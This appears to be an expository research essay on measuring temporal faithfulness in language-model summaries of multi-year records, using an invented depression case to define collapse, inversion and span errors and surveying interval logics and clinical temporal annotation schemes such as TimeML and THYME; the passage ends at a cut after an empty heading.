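# Measuring temporal faithfulness in language model summaries of events spread over years

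## What it means for a summary to get time right

Bao, Li and colleagues note in *FaithBench* (2024) that summarising documents is one of the most common uses of large language models. Many of these documents cover years of events, such as a patient's notes, a social worker's case file or a decade of news about one lawsuit. A summary of such a document can get the timing wrong even when it gets every person, drug and place right. A summary is temporally faithful if its source supports everything the summary states or implies about dates, order, frequency and duration.

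Temporal faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers disagree about what counts as an error and have mostly counted errors in summaries of short news articles, where little time passes.

### An invented record

The following case is invented. A woman has episodes of depression in March to June 2011, September 2014 to January 2015, and February to April 2019. She takes sertraline, an antidepressant, from October 2014 to September 2015. She divorces in January 2016. A model produces this summary:

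> She was depressed from 2011 to 2019. After her divorce she began sertraline, which she took for two years.

Both dates in the summary come from the record, as do the illness, the drug and the divorce, but the summary still contains three timing errors.

The first sentence describes three illnesses as one. An episode is one unbroken occurrence of an event or state, with a start and an end, and an intermittent event consists of several episodes separated by gaps. The enclosing span runs from the start of the first episode to the end of the last, which is 98 months here, counting whole months. She was depressed for 12 of those months, so the occupancy ratio (total length of the episodes divided by the enclosing span) is about 0.12. Reporting an intermittent event as if it filled its enclosing span is a collapse error.

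"After her divorce she began sertraline" is an inversion error, meaning that it reverses the order of two events in the source. In the record, she began the drug fifteen months before the divorce, about a month into her second episode, and had stopped taking it by the time she divorced. Most readers of the summary will also infer that the divorce led to the treatment.

"Two years" is a span error, meaning a wrong start, end or length for an event or for the gap between events. The course lasted twelve months but fell across two calendar years, 2014 and 2015, which could explain the error. Together, the span error and the inversion place the treatment somewhere between 2016 and 2018, when she was neither ill nor taking anything.

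The bad summary has nineteen words. So does this one:

> She had depressive episodes in 2011, 2014–15 and 2019. She took sertraline for a year, stopping before her divorce.

The revised summary leaves out the months, the year of the divorce and the fact that treatment began during the second episode, which a psychiatrist might well want. But the record supports everything in it, so a lack of space doesn't justify the errors in the original.

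A related failure that does not appear in the bad summary is false precision, which means giving a date finer than the source supports. The record gives only months, so the day in "She divorced on 14 January 2016" would be invented even if the month is right. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns hospital discharge notes for patients with psychiatric diagnoses into dated timelines. Its instructions to the model include the rule that "a wrong date is worse than a coarse one", and its error codes distinguish a date that is too precise from a date supplied where the note supports none.

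The other is misplacement relative to the present, where an old finding appears as a new one. For example, a 2021 summary that reads "She takes sertraline" presents a treatment that ended in 2015 as current. Relative phrases can easily cause this error. A note from November 2014 might read "started sertraline last month", which makes sense only relative to the document time, the date the author wrote the note. Copied unchanged into the 2021 summary, the phrase moves the start of treatment by more than six years.

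### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, and factual if it agrees with the world. Suppose a clerk mistyped the record and the woman really divorced in January 2015. A summary that gives 2016 is then faithful even though the date is wrong, and changing the date to 2015 would make the summary true but no longer faithful.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) includes a real example involving a date. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article never mentioned the year of the election, yet both the journalist's one-sentence summary and a model's summary included "2016". Maynez et al. call this an extrinsic hallucination, even though the year was correct, because it adds material that the source lacks. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents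 material that the source does contain. The collapse and the inversion in the invented summary are intrinsic, and a made-up day for the divorce would be extrinsic.

Maynez and colleagues would allow a summary true additions of this kind if they make it better and it stays factual. But across summaries of 500 BBC articles, they found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), however, reported in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that much hallucinated content agrees with world knowledge. The share that is true probably depends on the model, since Maynez and colleagues found it highest in systems pretrained on large amounts of text. The argument for true additions has little force for a private person's record, where faithfulness is the standard that matters. Training may give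 a model the date London elected a mayor, but it cannot supply the date this woman divorced, so a date that the record does not support is a guess.

The literature uses "factuality" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) attributes the confusion to different meanings of "fact". Some researchers mean world knowledge, while others mean the source document, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) use the second meaning in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. They write "factuality" throughout but treat the article as the source of facts, so their figures measure faithfulness.

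### Event time and the order of telling

A text can mention events out of order and still be faithful. "She divorced in January 2016. She had stopped sertraline the previous September" puts the later event first, but the date and the word "had" show which came first. Without such cues, readers infer the order of events from the order of the sentences. Most readers of "She divorced. She began sertraline" will assume that the divorce came first, so a summary can make an inversion error without using a word such as "after".

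Zhang and colleagues apply this distinction when they score summaries. They count an event under the wrong date as an error, but they don't penalize a summary for the order in which it presents correctly dated groups of events. The definition in *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in summaries of novels, is less clear. Its "temporal" class covers summaries that invert or scramble the sequence of events "as they occurred in the source text". In a novel with flashbacks, that could mean the order in which events happen in the story or the order in which the novel tells them. A summary that moves a flashback to its chronological place would be wrong only under the second reading. This ambiguity may partly explain why the benchmark's two annotators agreed less on temporal errors than on any other type, though they still agreed well (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.82,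 against 1.00 for several other types).

### False, misleading or merely brief

The collapse error has milder relatives:

- "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019" is false on its ordinary reading. It puts her in a depression in June 2013, when she was well.
- "She had depression between 2011 and 2019" is literally true, since all three episodes fall between those years. Many readers will still picture eight years of illness.
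- "She has a history of depression" omits the dates and the number of episodes and misleads nobody about either. Whether the omission is harmless depends on the reader. A doctor deciding how long to continue a drug may need to know that there were three episodes.

Annotation rules differ on which omissions and generalizations count as errors. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tell annotators to accept a summary sentence that omits details, even all of them, and one that replaces specific terms with broader ones, as long as it keeps the original information. These rules don't settle whether "from 2011 to 2019" can replace three sets of dates. A lenient annotator could pass it as a broader term, while a strict one could fail it because the gaps between the dates were part of the original information.

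*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) adds "ambiguous" as a third verdict. One of its categories of ambiguity is conflation, in which a summary sentence inappropriately merges distinct pieces of information, making its truth hard to judge. "She had depression between 2011 and 2019" reasonably fits this category. But "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019" seems unfaithful rather than ambiguous, because it is false for any month in a gap between episodes.

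Bao and colleagues also sort unsupported spans of text into three classes. A span is "benign" if it is clearly unsupported but a reader would accept or welcome it, "questionable" if people would disagree about whether it is an error at all, and "unwanted" otherwise. Calling 2019 "the year before the pandemic" would be benign. Annotators agreed less when they used more labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.75 on summaries that were either fully consistent or unwanted, and 0.58 once "questionable" became a third class beside "unwanted" and everything acceptable. Misleading statements about time are likely to fall into the "questionable" class.

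Zhang and colleagues score a summary separately for faithfulness and timing, and they don't lower either score merely because an event is missing. This suits the measurement of temporal faithfulness, but it means a summary can avoid every timing error by not saying when events happened.

### Where general error typologies put time

Most schemes for classifying errors in summaries were not designed specifically to capture errors about time. The best documented of the older ones is FRANK, the typology and dataset of Pagnoni and colleagues, which divides these errors between two classes. A circumstance error is a mistake in the additional information about a single event, such as its place, time or manner. In their example, a vaccine was approved in 2019, after an outbreak in 2014, but the summary dates the approval to 2014. A discourse link error is a mistake in the relation between statements,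 including their order in time and their causal connection. In their example, the summary puts human trials before the sequencing of the virus, when the sequencing came first.

Three crowd workers judged each sentence of 2,250 news summaries, all generated by pre-2021 systems that newer models have since replaced. By majority vote, 60% of the summaries contained at least one error. Of those faulty summaries, 13% had a circumstance error and 3% had a discourse link error, or roughly 8% and 2% of all summaries. Errors of time must be rarer still, because circumstance errors also include wrong places and discourse link errors also include wrong causes. The figure for link errors is also low because nearly half the summaries were single sentences, which cannot contain a wrong link between sentences. The longer summaries averaged three sentences, and 0% to 9% of the faulty ones had a link error,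 depending on the system.

None of this gives a rate for collapse errors, and reanalyzing the labels would not produce one, because Pagnoni and colleagues define their classes by grammar. Their circumstance class covers details of one event, and their link class covers relations between two statements. A collapse merges three events into one within a single statement, whose two dates both appear in the source. An annotator who noticed the problem might label it "circumstance", which would make it indistinguishable from a wrong city. Even an inversion is hard to classify. "She divorced, then began sertraline" contains a wrong link, but in "After her divorce she began sertraline" the error looks like a circumstance of beginning the drug.

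Later work made errors about time harder to identify. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, pooled nine annotated datasets into one benchmark, AggreFact, and merged their typologies. They discarded discourse errors as uncommon and put FRANK's circumstance errors into a class of noun-phrase errors along with its faulty pronouns, so a wrong year and an unclear "they" now count as the same type of error. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, brought back a "circumstantial" class that covers time, duration and location, but they have no class for order. They also took their FRANK labels from the merged version, so their inventory shows no circumstantial labels for FRANK, although Pagnoni and colleagues had collected them. Dropping a rare class is reasonable for short news articles, but there is no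 reason to expect the class to stay rare in a summary of ten years of notes, where almost every sentence dates or orders something.

Schemes for other kinds of text classify errors differently. *CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021), which covers summaries of conversations, has a class for circumstantial errors (the USA founded in 1767 instead of 1776) and a separate class for tense errors, as when "the children will go to the library" becomes "the children went". The tense class is the nearest general equivalent of misplacement relative to the present. However, *CONFIT* defines errors against a human-written reference summary and counts missing information as an error, so it measures something other than faithfulness to the source. The "temporal" class in *LongNovel* contains only reversed or scrambled order. A wrong duration such as "two years" would count as a numerical error, alongside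 wrong ages and sums of money, and no class covers lost gaps.

Zhang and colleagues require that summaries not merge events with different dates or date ranges under one date. Of the rules for timing, this comes closest to catching a collapse. Three depressive episodes listed under "2011 to 2019" would break it, but so would two unrelated events under one heading, so a count of violations would include errors other than collapses.

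The table gives the likeliest home for each error in the invented summary, judging by the published definitions.

| Scheme | Collapse ("from 2011 to 2019") | Inversion ("after her divorce") | Span ("two years") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues, FRANK | No clear class; perhaps circumstance | Discourse link or circumstance | Circumstance |
| Tang and colleagues, AggreFact | No clear class; perhaps noun phrase | Noun phrase or predicate | Noun phrase |
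| Xu and colleagues | Circumstantial, as a wrong duration | No clear class | Circumstantial |
| Tang and colleagues, CONFIT | No clear class; perhaps circumstantial | No clear class; perhaps circumstantial | Circumstantial |
| *LongNovel* | No class | Temporal | Numerical |
| Zhang and colleagues | Invalid grouping | Wrong date | Wrong date range or altered value |

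## Representing episodes, gaps and order formally

These schemes have trouble with collapse errors largely because they give each event a single place in time. Research on temporal reasoning in artificial intelligence has more exact notations, one for the order of events and another for events with gaps.

### Allen's thirteen relations

The standard notation for order comes from Allen's *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (1983). Allen wanted computers to make the inferences about time that people make effortlessly when they follow a story, where many events are undated and the text only places them relative to each other. The paper mentions medical records as one application in which the time course of events is critical.

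The basic unit is the interval, with a start and a later end. Allen avoided instants because they cause problems when something changes. When someone turns on a light, a period of darkness ends and a period of light begins. If both periods include the moment of switching, the light is both on and off at that moment, and if neither does, it is neither. One fix, which Allen thought artificial, is to have each interval include its first moment but not its last. *Primitives and Units for Time Specification* (Ladkin, 1986) adopts this rule for calendar units. "March to June 2011" then runs from the first moment of March up to, but not including, the first moment of July, a span of four months. A brief event such as a divorce gets a very short interval.

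Interval X starts at x₁ and ends at x₂, and interval Y starts at y₁ and ends at y₂. Any two intervals stand in exactly one of thirteen relations. Each relation has a converse, which describes the same arrangement as a relation of Y to X. "Equals" is its own converse and the other twelve relations form six pairs, so seven rows cover all thirteen.

| Relation | Endpoint condition | Converse | Example |
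|---|---|---|---|
| X before Y | x₂ < y₁ | after | Her course of sertraline is before her divorce |
| X meets Y | x₂ = y₁ | met by | 2014 meets 2015 |
| X overlaps Y | x₁ < y₁ < x₂ < y₂ | overlapped by | Her second episode overlaps the sertraline |
| X starts Y | x₁ = y₁ and x₂ < y₂ | started by | January 2015 starts 2015 |
| X during Y | y₁ < x₁ and x₂ < y₂ | contains | March 2015 is during the sertraline |
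| X finishes Y | y₁ < x₁ and x₂ = y₂ | finished by | December 2015 finishes 2015 |
| X equals Y | x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₂ | equals | The first quarter of 2015 equals January to March 2015 |

Comparing each endpoint of interval X with each endpoint of interval Y takes four comparisons with three possible outcomes each, which gives 81 patterns. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that only thirteen of these can occur, because every interval must start before it ends.

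A text often leaves the exact relation open. "Her depression lifted while she was taking sertraline" fits three relations (overlaps, starts and during), because the depression could have begun before, when or after she started the drug. Allen represents such a statement as the set of relations it allows. Some of the 2¹³ (8,192) possible sets express constraints that approximate dates cannot, for example that two events did not happen at the same time.

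Composition derives new relations from known ones. Suppose an undated note adds that the woman in the invented record started a new job while she was on sertraline and kept it after she stopped. Call her second episode E, the course of sertraline S and the job J. E overlaps S, so e₁ < s₁ < e₂ < s₂. S overlaps J, so s₁ < j₁ < s₂ < j₂. Together, these inequalities show that the episode started before the job did (e₁ < s₁ < j₁) and ended before the job did (e₂ < s₂ < j₂). They don't determine whether the episode ended before the job started, so E may be before J, meet J or overlap J. A summary that reads "She was still depressed when she started her new job" states that E overlaps J, which the record doesn't establish.

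Other compositions give a single answer. For example, if E overlaps S and S is before the divorce, then E is before the divorce. Sakhawat and colleagues count 169 compositions of two basic relations, 97 of which give a single answer.

### Checking a summary's order against its source

A set of statements about time is satisfiable if some choice of start and end times makes them all true. The set implies a further statement if that statement is true under every such choice. Nebel and Bürckert give both definitions in *Reasoning about Temporal Relations*. These definitions can be used to sort a summary's claims about order into three kinds. A claim is supported if it is true on every timeline that fits the source, contradicted if it is true on none of them, and unsupported if it is true on some but not all. Contradicted and unsupported claims correspond to what Maynez and colleagues call intrinsic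 and extrinsic hallucinations.

"After her divorce she began sertraline" contradicts the record. In the record, she stopped the drug before the divorce began (s₂ < d₁), but in the summary, the divorce ended before she started the drug (d₂ < s₁). Together these give s₁ < s₂ < d₁ < d₂ < s₁, which would put the start of treatment before itself. An inversion error always produces a loop like this. The claim about the new job doesn't produce one, because it is true in some timelines that fit the record.

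People can write unsatisfiable descriptions too. Sakhawat and colleagues labelled every pair of selected events in 360 narratives with one of Allen's relations, and 32 of the resulting networks were unsatisfiable. In all 640 faulty triples, A meets B, B meets C, and A meets C. These relations can't all hold, because B fills the time between A and C, so A must be before C.

Satisfiability is hard to check when many relations are uncertain, because statements such as "these two events did not overlap" leave open which event came first. Thirty such statements allow about a billion combinations of orders. In the full algebra the problem is NP-hard, so any method guaranteed to solve it quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

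One member of that family is the problem of colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. Allen's relations can express this problem by giving each node an interval that meets, equals or is met by a fixed interval G. These three options are the colours. Any two intervals with the same colour share some time, because both end when G starts, both coincide with G, or both start when G ends. For every pair of linked nodes, a further statement requires that their intervals share no time. The statements are satisfiable exactly when the network has a valid colouring.

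Allen designed his own algorithm to be fast rather than complete. It composes two relations, removes from a third relation any possibility that the composition excludes, and repeats this until nothing changes. In Allen's two-sentence example, John was not in the room when the narrator touched the switch to turn on a light, but he was in the room later, when the light went out. The first sentence alone leaves open whether John was in the room before or after the narrator touched the switch. Once the second is added, the algorithm infers that he came in as the narrator finished touching the switch or later. However, the algorithm guarantees consistency only among three intervals at a time, and Allen gives a network of four intervals whose contradiction it does not detect.

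The problem becomes easy when every statement reduces to comparisons of endpoints that must all hold. "Her depression lifted while she was taking sertraline" reduces to s₁ < e₂ and e₂ < s₂. "She was depressed either before or after she took sertraline" doesn't, because it needs an "or" between two comparisons. When every pair of events has exactly one of the thirteen relations, a program can merge the endpoints that must coincide, draw an arrow from each earlier endpoint to each later one, and look for a loop. If there is a loop, the statements contradict each other; otherwise, a valid timeline exists. The program never has to guess, so its running time grows only polynomially with the number of events. The same holds for the larger "pointisable" class, which also allows endpoints to be "no later than" or "different from" one another. Nebel and Bürckert found a still larger polynomial-time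 class, which contains about a tenth of the 8,192 sets. No bigger class that includes all thirteen basic relations is tractable unless every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Temporal reasoning over most dated records takes little computation, because dates settle the relation between most pairs of events. If a record gives only months, though, the order of two events in the same month is unsettled. Extracting the relations from the text is harder, and language models still often get them wrong.

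### Why one interval cannot represent an intermittent event

In Allen's system, a condition that holds throughout an interval also holds throughout every interval inside it. Linguists call this the subinterval property. It lets a reader infer from "she was on sertraline from October 2014 to September 2015" that she was on it in March 2015.

The same rule makes a single interval unsuitable for her depression. Attaching "depressed" to the whole period from March 2011 to April 2019 implies that she was depressed throughout the two gaps, which total 86 months and include June 2013. Any shorter interval that contains two episodes has the same problem, because it also contains the gap between them. Three separate intervals would avoid these false inferences, but the notation would not mark them as episodes of one illness.

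Ladkin solved this by letting one event occupy a union of intervals, described in the paper as looking like a sequence of lines with gaps. One operation splits a union into its unbroken pieces, which are the episodes. Another, called "convexify", returns the smallest single interval that covers the whole union, which is the enclosing span. Ladkin also distinguishes "duration", the summed length of the pieces, from "diameter", the length of the enclosing span. The two are equal for an unbroken event. The occupancy ratio is the duration divided by the diameter, which for her depression is (4 + 5 + 3) ÷ 98, or about 0.12.

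A collapse error replaces a union of intervals with the single span that encloses them. The inverse of the ratio is the factor by which this exaggerates the duration, so "depressed from 2011 to 2019" overstates her time ill about eightfold.

The ratio doesn't show how many episodes there were, since two six-month episodes, one at each end of the same span, would also give 0.12. It also depends on where the record stops. Before the third episode, it was 9 months out of 47, or 0.19. The precision of the dates matters too, because counting whole months treats an episode from late March to early June as four months, although it could have lasted little more than two. With the same uncertainty in all three episodes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.12.

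Gaps also complicate order. Her sertraline treatment began after her first episode, overlapped her second and ended before her third, so none of Allen's thirteen relations describes how the treatment relates to the illness as a whole. Replacing the episodes with the single span that encloses them makes "during" seem to fit both the treatment and the divorce. A summary built on that span could easily also make the false claim that she divorced while depressed, when she had been well for a year.

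Ladkin's *Time Representation* (1986) gives a taxonomy of relations between events with gaps. *Primitives and Units* uses "always" and "sometimes" versions of Allen's relations between matching episodes. If each episode of depression had overlapped its own course of therapy, the depression would "always overlap" the therapy. In *Representation of Non-Convex Time Intervals and Propagation of Non-Convex Relations*, Bleisinger and Kröll record the relations between the pieces separately from the relation between the enclosing spans. This helps in checking summaries, because a summary can get the overall spans right while misrepresenting what happened inside them.

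Ligozat (1991), in *On Generalized Interval Calculi*, generalized Allen's relations to cover points, unbroken intervals and intervals with gaps together. This produces a very large number of relations. Counting the possible orders of endpoints gives 13 relations between two unbroken intervals, 85 between an unbroken interval and an event with three episodes, and 8,989 between two events with three episodes each. *Putting Non Convex Interval Mutual Relation Models into Practice* calls the full set unmanageable for industrial use and selects a subset with meanings close to Allen's.

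A union of intervals needs a start and an end for every episode, which a text may not give. Leban, McDonald and Forster (1986), in *A Representation for Collections of Temporal Intervals*, worked on appointment scheduling and built operators for expressions such as "the first of every month", which define a series by a rule rather than a list. Morris and colleagues (1993), in *Path Consistency in a Network of Non-Convex Intervals*, introduced "n-intervals" for recurring periods whose number may be unknown. "She has had several episodes of depression" fits this idea well. A summary can use that wording when the record lists three dated episodes, because three counts as several. Changing "several" in the record to "three" in the summary adds information that the source lacks.

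### Which sentences entail continuity

Whether a sentence denies the gaps depends partly on its verb. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, note that the temporal structure of an event comes partly from the expression itself, a feature that linguists call lexical aspect, and partly from the surrounding text. Four kinds of expression matter here:

- States, such as "be depressed" or "own a house", have the subinterval property in full.
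- Activities, such as "walk" or "argue", have it down to a certain size. Someone who walked for an hour also walked for the first ten minutes of it, but half a second of lifting one foot is hardly walking.
- Bounded events, such as "write a thesis", lack it. Someone who wrote a thesis from 2010 to 2014 did not write a thesis in 2012, only part of one.
- Habituals, such as "she smokes" or "she takes sertraline", describe a pattern of repeated acts. The pattern behaves like a state and the acts do not. A daily tablet takes a few seconds to swallow, yet she was "on sertraline" all day.

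A date range can therefore allow gaps in one sentence and rule them out in another. "She wrote her thesis from 2010 to 2014" stays true if she dropped it for a year in the middle, because it does not imply that she worked on it throughout. "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019" implies that she was depressed for the whole period.

One way to test whether a sentence entails continuous illness is to add a gap and see whether the two conflict. "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019, but she was well for most of that time" sounds like a correction, so the first half entails continuity. (It doesn't entail that she was already ill on 1 January 2011, since "2011" doesn't specify the month.) "She had episodes between 2011 and 2019, and she was well for most of that time" is consistent. "Between" gives only the outer limits of the episodes, and the plural "episodes" suggests that there were gaps. "She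 has a history of depression, and she was well for most of the past decade" is also consistent.

"She smoked for ten years" can describe either one unbroken stretch or a total. Suppose she smoked from January 1990 to January 1995 and again from January 2000 to January 2005. She smoked for ten years in all, so the sentence is true as a total and false as a single stretch. "She smoked from 1990 to 2005" is false, and so is "She smoked for fifteen years" on either reading. Many readers will probably picture one stretch unless the writer adds "in total" or "on and off". Annotators will disagree about the sentence if some check it only against the total and others look for an unbroken ten years.

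Habituals also require a decision about what counts as a gap. A missed tablet doesn't interrupt a course of sertraline, but three months without tablets does. This decision changes the number of episodes and therefore the occupancy ratio, so anyone who reports the ratio should also report the shortest break that counts as a gap.

### When a summary may leave out the gaps

One might object that this is too strict a standard for a summary. A one-page summary of ten years of notes must omit most of the details, and the gaps between episodes are details, so counting their omission as an error would make every short summary unfaithful.

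The objection fails because omitting a gap is different from denying it. A coarser statement is consistent with more timelines than the source is, including the true one. "She had episodes between 2011 and 2019" fits the record, and it would also fit two episodes or five. Collapsing the episodes into "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019" appears to leave something out, but it adds false information that rules out the record's timeline. It isn't coarser in the relevant sense, since it makes a definite claim about June 2013 and the first sentence makes none.

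Literal truth is too weak a standard because a literally true sentence can still mislead. Under a better test, a coarser statement is faithful if every interpretation it suggests is true of the source. "She has a history of depression" and "She had three depressive episodes between 2011 and 2019" both pass. "She had depression between 2011 and 2019" fails because it suggests unbroken illness, though a small change in wording would fix it.

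The weakness of this test is the word "invites", since almost any sentence will mislead somebody. One way to make it usable is to show several readers only the summary and ask them a question with a known answer, such as "Was she depressed in June 2013?" The sentence invites that reading if a large share say yes, but not if they say they can't tell. Someone still has to choose that share, and it should probably be lower where a mistake could change a patient's treatment.

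The test also permits many omissions that nobody would call errors. "She worked at the hospital from 2010 to 2015" leaves out weekends, holidays and a month of sick leave, but she remained employed throughout, so readers would be right to infer that she held the job for five years.

Chronic illnesses that remit are harder to judge. A person with relapsing multiple sclerosis may have no symptoms for years but still has the disease. "She had multiple sclerosis from 2011 to 2019" is therefore true even if she had remissions, while "She had numbness in her legs from 2011 to 2019" may be false. The word "depression" can mean the illness or the mood. Psychiatrists diagnose recurrent depressive disorder in people who are currently well, so "She had recurrent depression from 2011 to 2019" could be true even when "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019" is false.

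The verdict should then depend on what the source treats as continuing. If a psychiatrist wrote in 2013 "recurrent depressive disorder, currently in remission", the record supports a disorder that lasted through the gap. If it only lists three episodes, joining them into one disorder is a clinical inference by the summarizer, even if a reasonable one. A patient in partial remission, who has improved but still sleeps badly, is neither clearly in an episode nor clearly out of one. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual counts two depressive episodes as separate only if at least two months pass in which the patient doesn't meet the criteria for one. Under that rule a six-week improvement leaves a single episode, while a summarizer who goes by the patient's own account might report two. Sakhawat and colleagues mention extensions of Allen's algebra that give intervals gradual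 edges, but someone would still have to decide how ill a person must be to count as depressed.

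## What temporal annotation schemes record

To check a summary's timing with these notations, someone must first turn the source text into events, dates and relations. Annotation schemes are sets of rules for doing this by hand. They specify which words to mark, which relations to choose from, and which pairs of events to skip, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of events. Annotations can reveal an error in a summary only if the rules required annotators to record the detail that the summary gets wrong.

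### TimeML on two sentences

Most later schemes derive from TimeML (2004), a markup language for events and times. Suppose the invented record contains this note, dated November 2014:

> She says her depression returned in September after three years. She began taking sertraline last month, once a day.

The annotator starts by marking the events and assigning each to one of seven classes. "Says" is a reporting event and "depression" is a state. "Returned" and "began" are aspectual because each describes a phase of another event. "Taking" is an occurrence. "Sertraline" names a drug, so it gets no event tag.

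Time expressions come next, each with a type and a value in a standard format:

| Expression | Type | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "September" | Date | 2014-09 |
| "three years" | Duration | P3Y (a period of three years) |
| "last month" | Date | 2014-10 |
| "once a day" | Set | P1D (a period of one day), with a frequency of one |

A fourth type, "time", covers times of day such as "9.15 on Tuesday". The annotator needs the document time to resolve "September" and "last month". Values keep the precision of the source, so 2014-09 has no day, and a summary that says "9 September 2014" is visibly more precise than the note. The set type is for regular recurrence, such as a daily tablet, so it can't represent her depression, which recurred at no fixed interval.

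Three kinds of link then connect the tagged words:

- Temporal links give the relation between two events, two times, or an event and a time. "Returned" falls within 2014-09 and "began" within 2014-10. A program can infer from this that the depression returned before the treatment began.
- Aspectual links connect a phase to its event. "Began" initiates "taking", and "returned" reinitiates "depression".
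- Subordination links mark events that the text presents as reported, possible or intended. "Says" introduces "returned" as the patient's own account.

The "reinitiates" link is direct evidence against collapsing the two episodes into one, since a depression can only return if it had stopped. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* has a similar relation for an event that starts again. But annotators can add such a link only where the writer used a word like "returned". They can't add one if the file describes her as depressed in 2011 and in 2014 without saying that the depression came back.

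TimeML also has a tag for separate instances of one event. If a note reads "depressed in 2011, 2014 and 2019", the annotator can create three instances of the word "depressed" and link each to its own year. This comes close to Ladkin's union of intervals, because the three instances share one event identifier. It works when a writer lists all the episodes in one phrase, but when three notes each mention one episode, the annotator records three separate events.

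The bigger problem for multi-year records is that the rules leave out habits and most long-term states. Annotators mark only states that are transient or that the text explicitly places in time. In *Adapting Event Extractors to Medical Data*, Naik, Lehman and Rosé (2020) note that this excludes habits such as "I take my blood pressure regularly" and long-term states such as "The patient has a long history of COPD" (a chronic lung disease). In the invented note, "depression" and "taking" qualify because "returned" and "began" describe changes in them. If the note had read "She takes sertraline and has a long history of depression", the annotator might have marked neither, though these are probably the two facts a summary most needs. Naik and colleagues added both categories to their guidelines for medical text. Two experts still agreed well on which words were events (a kappa of 0.87 on clinical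 notes and 0.83 on transcripts of consultations), but the test covered only one document of each kind.

### What clinical schemes add

Styler, Bethard and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Annotation in the Clinical Domain*, adapted the international standard version of TimeML to Mayo Clinic notes about patients with brain or colon cancer. Their scheme and corpus are called THYME, for "Temporal Histories of Your Medical Events". An event in THYME is anything that would appear on a detailed timeline of the patient's care. This includes drugs and disorders, so "sertraline" is annotated as the event of taking the drug and "depression" as the event of having the disorder.

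Annotators also label every event by its relation to the document time: before it, overlapping it, beginning before it and continuing into it, or after it. In the November 2014 note, the sertraline began before the document time and continues. This label is the most direct check on whether an event is misplaced relative to the present, but it is hard to assign consistently. Two annotators agreed on it with an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.95 for whether an event was actual, hypothetical, hedged or generic.

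To avoid labelling every pair of events, annotators place events in "narrative containers", which are stretches of time that contain other events. In one example, 19 December contains an operation, the operation contains an incision, and the incision contains bleeding, so the bleeding happened on 19 December. In the released sample of 107 documents from 35 colon cancer patients, 64% of the 7,935 temporal links are "contains" and only 13% are "before", so most of the order of events has to come from comparing the containers.

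Events inside the same container often have no recorded order. Styler and colleagues give the example of a note headed "Jan 2013" that lists a colonoscopy, biopsies, a pathology result and the removal of a tumour. A doctor knows the order, but the note gives only the month, so annotators following the guidelines leave the order unmarked. Some annotators found this frustrating. A summary that put the removal before the colonoscopy would look absurd to an oncologist but would still be consistent with the annotations.

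Even with containers, annotators often linked different pairs. Their agreement (F1) was 0.50 on which pairs to link and 0.45 when the relation also had to match. Styler and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to whether a pair needed an explicit link, rather than to which relation it had.

THYME is unusual in having a label for events with gaps, the value INTERMITTENT of its "contextual aspect" attribute. "She has been vomiting since June" gets this value because nobody vomits continuously for months. Swelling and fever are assumed constant by default, so "She has had swelling since June" doesn't get it, but "occasional swelling" and "occasional bouts of fever" do.

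Annotators agreed on this attribute almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.995. Styler and colleagues don't report how many of the sample's 15,769 events received the value INTERMITTENT, and without that count the agreement is hard to interpret, because two annotators who left nearly every event at the default would also agree almost perfectly. The paper also gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.993, a statistic meant to correct for chance agreement, but the correction probably doesn't account for how common the default is. If the F1 is the share of events given the same value, the two figures imply that chance alone would produce disagreement on about 76% of events. The same attribute has three values in E3C, a clinical corpus, and with three values chance disagreement can't exceed 67%.

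The label also records only that an event had gaps, not how many or when, so it can't distinguish three bouts of vomiting from thirty. It describes a single mention in a single note, but the gaps in the woman's depression lasted years and fell between notes. Each note written during an episode could correctly describe her as continuously depressed, so no mention would receive the value INTERMITTENT.

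The specification also includes a "permanence" attribute, which the annotators did not apply because it requires medical knowledge. A PERMANENT disease, such as multiple sclerosis, persists from its first mention to the end of the patient's timeline, while a FINITE one, such as influenza, counts as cured once later notes stop mentioning it. Neither value suits recurrent depression. PERMANENT would fill the gaps between episodes and so build a collapse error into the reference timeline, while FINITE would lose the connection between episodes.

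*Clinical TempEval* (Bethard, Pustejovsky and colleagues, 2014) describes a plan for a shared task on the THYME corpus in which systems predict an event's type, polarity, degree and modality, but not its contextual aspect. Researchers who use THYME data may therefore never see the intermittent label tested. The annotators also didn't convert time expressions into the calendar values needed to check a date or a duration. A separate project added those values later, according to Clinical TempEval's data page.

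The other widely used clinical corpus comes from the 2012 challenge run by i2b2, an American medical informatics project. *Knowledge-rich temporal relation identification and classification in clinical notes* describes its 310 hospital discharge summaries, each with a history of the illness and an account of the hospital stay. Bethard and colleagues call its guidelines essentially a subset of THYME's. Annotators marked dates, times, durations and frequencies, and the organisers merged the original relations into "before", "after" and "overlap". "Overlap" doesn't distinguish a treatment that covered a whole episode from one that covered only its last week. Without narrative containers to narrow the choice, annotators agreed on which pairs to link even less than THYME's annotators did, with an F1 of 0.39.

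### Which pairs of events get a label

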